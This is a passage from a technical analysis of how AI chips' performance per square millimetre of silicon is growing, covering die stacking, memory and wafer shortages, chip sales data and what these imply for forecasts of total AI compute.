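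Only projections are available for training. NVIDIA projects in its datasheet that four Rubin GPUs at 1,800 watts each will train large models in FP8 up to six times as fast as four Grace Hopper chips, which use the same generation of GPU as the H100. Rubin's peak FP8 performance is 8.8 times the H100's. Per square millimetre of silicon, the projected training speed-up is about 3.1x, or 1.32x a year over four years, which is slower than the 1.46x annual growth in peak performance.

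### Stacking one die on another

Nvidia has so far enlarged its GPUs by placing dies side by side. That becomes harder as packages grow. Cnews.cz's *GPU Rubin od Nvidie detailně odhaleno* (2026) mentions reports that Nvidia cancelled a version with four large dies because of technical problems. The alternative is to stack processor dies. AMD has done this since the MI300X of 2023, which stacks compute dies on larger dies that hold cache and input-output circuits. Ibarra and colleagues expect Nvidia's Feynman generation to use a similar design.

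When dies are stacked, "area" can mean either the footprint, which is the area the stack covers in the package, or the total silicon area, which is the combined area of all its dies. Suppose an 800-square-millimetre die performs 2,000 trillion operations per second, with half its area used for arithmetic and half for cache and input-output. A designer moves the cache and input-output circuits to a new die underneath, doubles them, and fills the whole upper die with arithmetic.

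| Design | Trillion operations per second | Footprint (mm²) | Total silicon (mm²) | Per mm² of footprint | Per mm² of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 2,000 | 800 | 800 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two dies side by side | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two dies stacked | 4,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Stacking two logic dies doubles performance per unit of footprint, but a wafer still provides the same amount of computation. Footprint is the right measure for estimating how much computing power fits in a package or how far packaging capacity will go. A forecast based on chip production, such as Dean's, should use total silicon area instead. The export rule also adds up the areas of the logic dies, so stacking them would not change a chip's performance density.

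In an intermediate case, the lower die uses an older process. The design then needs only 800 square millimetres of the newest silicon, and performance per square millimetre of that silicon doubles. This would help if the newest wafers were the scarce resource, but like Rubin's input-output chiplets, it is a one-time gain.

Stacking can also bring gains that don't depend on how one counts area. Vertical connections can cover the whole face of a die instead of only its edges, so they can carry more data over shorter distances. That would save energy and help keep the arithmetic circuits busy. It would mostly improve actual speed, which a specification sheet might not show.

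The main drawback is heat. The stack in the example produces about twice as much heat as a single die but has the same surface area in contact with the cold plate. If the plate is on top, heat from the lower die must also pass through the upper one, so it makes sense to put the arithmetic circuits on top and the cooler cache underneath, as AMD does.

Two layers of arithmetic would be much harder to cool. If the cold plate could remove no more heat than before, each layer would have to run on half the power. Under the cube rule, its clock would slow to about 0.79 times the original speed. Together the two layers would do 1.59 times as much work as one die on the same footprint and total power. But they would contain twice as much silicon, so performance per square millimetre of silicon would fall by about a fifth.

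## What the rate does to forecasts of total AI compute

To forecast total computing power, one also needs to know how much silicon factories will turn into AI chips. A year's new computing power is:

new compute = performance per mm² × mm² of AI chips produced

Dean measures both silicon area and performance per unit of area relative to the H100. For 2025, the forecast has enough silicon for 9 million H100-sized chips, with an average of 1.22 times the H100's performance per unit of area, which makes 11 million H100-equivalents. Growth rates multiply in the same way, so at 1.35x a year for performance per unit of area and 1.65x for area, new compute grows 2.23x a year, close to the 2.25x in the forecast.

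The table shows how much yearly production of AI compute would grow over five years if performance per unit area rose 1.35x, 1.2x (Dean's long-run guess) or 1.1x a year. The third column keeps Dean's 1.65x yearly growth in chip area. The last column uses 1.25x, the growth in chip area Dean expected after 2027, when wafers would start to run short.

| Performance per area, yearly growth | Performance per area after five years | New compute, area growing 1.65x a year | New compute, area growing 1.25x a year |
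|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35x | 4.5x | 55x | 14x |
| 1.2x | 2.5x | 30x | 7.6x |
| 1.1x | 1.6x | 20x | 4.9x |

If performance per unit area grows 1.2x a year instead of 1.35x, production in the fifth year is about 45 per cent lower in both columns. It reaches the faster case's fifth-year level 10 months late if factories increase the silicon area they produce by 1.65x a year, and 17 months late if they increase it by only 1.25x.

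The assumption matters less over the period that AI 2027 covers. If performance per unit of area grew by 1.2x a year from 2024 and Dean's figures for chip area stayed the same, production in 2027 would be 39 million H100-equivalents instead of 60 million. The world's total stock at the end of that year would fall by a smaller share, from 100 million to about 78 million, because it includes chips from earlier years.

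### When silicon is the scarce input

If wafer supply limits chip production, a gain in performance per square millimetre adds directly to total computing power. If something else is the limit, such as memory, power or money, total computing power is the supply of that input multiplied by the computing power obtained per gigabyte, watt or dollar.

The difference can be large, as it is for memory. The next table compares total processing performance (TPP) per unit of area with TPP per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

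| GPU | Memory (gigabytes) | TPP per mm² (H100 = 1) | TPP per gigabyte (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 192 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| B300 | 288 | 1.8 | 0.98 |
| Rubin | 288 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

From the H100 to the B300, performance per unit of area rose 1.8-fold, but Nvidia added memory just as fast, so a fixed supply of memory provided no more computing power. Rubin provides more computing power per gigabyte in FP8 and FP4, because it is much faster in those formats and has the same amount of memory as the B300. In 16-bit arithmetic, it still performs only 1.1 times as many operations per gigabyte as the H100.

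Memory and packaging were the tighter limits in 2024 and 2025, as Dean expected. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98 per cent of the supply of TSMC's CoWoS advanced packaging in the last quarter of 2024. Their share fell to about 84 per cent a year later as TSMC expanded, while their share of the HBM market rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent. They used only about 10 per cent of the most advanced logic wafers (the N5 and N3 families and their equivalents) in 2025, or about 12 per cent according to a related Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls wafers a softer constraint, since AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for them.

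AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's N5 and N3 output in 2023, and Dean calculated that they would need no more than about 40 per cent of capacity by 2027, even if production doubled every year.

Wafers nevertheless became scarce in 2026. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. These shares include the processors and network chips that go into AI servers. The paper forecast that TSMC would run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026 and still fall short of demand for the next two years. TSMC needs more cleanroom space before it can install more machines.

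Later reports also describe a shortage of N3 capacity. According to TrendForce (2026), capacity rose from around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, but demand still far exceeded it. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reports that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15 per cent.

Dean's 40 per cent may not be far off for N5 and N3 combined. If TSMC makes 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026 and as many N5 wafers as in 2025 (about 2.2 million), the N3 wafers used for AI would alone be over a quarter of the combined total, and Nvidia is still making many Blackwell chips on N5. The mistake was to treat N5 and N3 capacity as interchangeable, because a company can't move an N3 design to an N5 line without redoing much of the work. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main AI chips to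 N3 at about the same time.

AI companies can still get more wafers by taking them from other customers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. But this source of growth is running out. If TSMC adds no capacity, raising AI's share of N3 output from 60 to 86 per cent gives it 1.4 times as many wafers, while raising it from 86 to 100 per cent gives only 1.16 times as many. After that, growth in chip area would have to come from new N3 lines, N2, or Samsung and Intel.

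The shortage makes performance per unit of area more important than it was when Dean wrote the forecast, but it isn't the only limit. Those additional Rubin GPUs would also need memory, and Epoch AI expects HBM to stay scarce through 2027. Chiam and colleagues add that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the ratio could rise to nearly four with the HBM4 in Rubin. The extra wafer capacity needed for HBM4 therefore offsets some of Rubin's gain per gigabyte.

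### Computing power sold since 2024

Total computing power has grown slightly faster than Dean forecast. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Dean's figures for yearly production grow 2.2x a year from 2024 to 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with the stock of 18 million that Dean forecast.

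Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3x a year since 2022 is higher partly because it includes the 2023 surge.

Splitting the 2.5x into chip area and performance per unit of area is harder, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks units, computing power, cost and electrical power, but not silicon area. Combining two other Epoch AI datasets, one on chip spending and one on wafer use, allows a rough split for 2025.

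| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Using TPP | Using 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold | 3.1x | about 2.7x |
| Advanced wafers used for AI chips | about 2.2x | about 2.2x |
| Computing power per wafer | about 1.4x | about 1.2x |

The first row comes from multiplying each chip's performance per dollar by the amount buyers spent on it. TPP gives a higher figure because it counts the B300 at its FP4 speed, while the 8-bit column uses the chip's much lower FP8 speed. The second row uses the four large designers' share of advanced wafers, which rose from 7.1 per cent of about 2.5 million to 10 per cent of about 3.8 million.

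The 8-bit result makes sense because buyers switched from mostly H100s and H200s to mostly Blackwell chips within about a year, and the B200 is 1.29 times as fast as the H100 per unit of area in FP8.

Dean had forecast that area would grow 1.64x and performance per unit of area 1.36x in the same year. On these estimates, computing power grew faster than forecast because factories made many more AI chips, not because the chips were better than expected.

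The per-wafer figures are too uncertain to distinguish 1.2x from 1.35x. Nvidia had around 700,000 unsold H200s and many unfinished chips at the end of 2025, which count as wafers used but not as computing power sold. If a tenth of the 2025 wafers went into chips that were unsold that year, and none of the 2024 wafers did, the 8-bit gain rises from 1.2x to 1.4x. The sales data also include Chinese chips that the wafer estimate leaves out. In all of these versions, the increase in wafers still contributed more to the growth in computing power than the improvement in performance per wafer.

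Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The capacity measure includes memory and communication between chips.

### Performance per dollar

Some forecasters start from a budget instead of a number of wafers. They need performance per dollar, which Epoch AI finds has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. The two rates are related:

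operations per dollar = operations per mm² × mm² per dollar

Performance per dollar and performance per square millimetre grow at different rates whenever the price of a square millimetre changes. At the end of 2025, a GB300 (the B300 as Nvidia sells it in its large systems) provided 2.33 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100, but only about 1.8 times as much per square millimetre. The remaining factor of 1.3 came from a lower price per square millimetre, because the GB300 cost more than the H100 but had about twice the processor area.

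Wafer prices are unlikely to explain most such changes, because processor dies are a small part of what buyers pay for. Epoch AI's median estimates are $17,500 for an N5 wafer and $20,000 for an N3 wafer, so a move to N3 makes each square millimetre about 14 per cent more expensive to produce. Epoch AI also finds that processor dies made up only 13 to 14 per cent of component costs in 2024 and 2025, while memory's share rose from 52 to 63 per cent.

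The components cost about $52 billion in 2025, and buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips. The logic wafers cost $7 billion, or about 4 per cent of what buyers spent. A 15 per cent increase in wafer prices would add less than 1 per cent to the price of a chip if Nvidia passed on only its extra cost.

Profit margins have a much larger effect. Epoch AI assumes that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raises performance per dollar by 15 per cent before inflation with no change to the chip. It also counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their suppliers, but Nvidia's at the full sale price. As a result, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar. If Google and Amazon use more of their own chips, average performance per dollar rises even if no chip improves.

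The number format also affects estimates of performance per dollar. The GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200 when measured in TPP, but about 15 per cent less in FP8, because Nvidia increased its FP4 speed but not its FP8 speed. Average performance per dollar rose 1.9x from 2024 to 2025 in TPP and about 1.7x in 8-bit operations.

The 1.49x rate is thus compatible with 1.35x per unit of area, or with much less. It is also based on only 12 quarters of data. Multiplying it by growth in wafer production would count part of the change in prices as growth in computing power.

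### Later forecasts

Some later forecasts build on Dean's work without using the 1.35x rate directly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, draws heavily on the AI 2027 forecast but projects slower long-run growth, mainly because of the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips. It projects that growth in global AI compute will slow from around 2.2x a year now to 1.25x a year by 2031.

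This forecast measures AI compute in gigawatts, rising from about 30 at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Its growth rates are not directly comparable with Dean's 2.25x, which refers to H100-equivalents, because a gigawatt of newer chips does more computing than a gigawatt of older ones. If operations per watt grew by 1.26x a year for five years, as in Dean's forecast, the twelvefold increase in power would mean about 39 times as much computing power, or about 20 times as much at 1.1x a year.

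Measuring compute in gigawatts also changes comparisons between countries. China has about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because its chips are less efficient.

Performance per unit of area matters most if a shortage of EUV machines limits the number of advanced wafers. Europe 2031 estimates that about 700 machines could exist by 2031 and that half their capacity would be enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips.

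Other forecasts simply extend the trend in total computing power. The news report *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) uses Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time to project growth from about 20 million AI chips to about 200 million by the end of 2028. The 20 million matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would be much smaller. The added 180 million H100-equivalents would match the FP8 performance of about 20 million Rubin GPUs.

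This kind of projection still depends on performance per unit of area, because slower chip improvement means factories have to make more silicon. The table shows what it would take for sales to grow 2.5x a year from 2025 to 2028. Its last column assumes that AI chips used 10 per cent of advanced wafers in 2025 and that the yield of working chips per wafer stays the same.

| Performance per area, yearly growth | Yearly growth in chip area needed | Chip area in 2028 (2025 = 1) | Wafers needed in 2028, as a share of all advanced wafers made in 2025 |
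|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35x | 1.85x | 6.4 | 64% |
| 1.2x | 2.1x | 9.0 | 90% |
| 1.1x | 2.3x | 11.7 | 117% |

Dean expected advanced wafer capacity to grow by about 15 per cent a year, which would reduce AI's share to 42, 59 or 77 per cent of the total by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that actual output grew faster, by about 1.5x in 2025, although some of that growth may have come from TSMC using its existing lines more fully.
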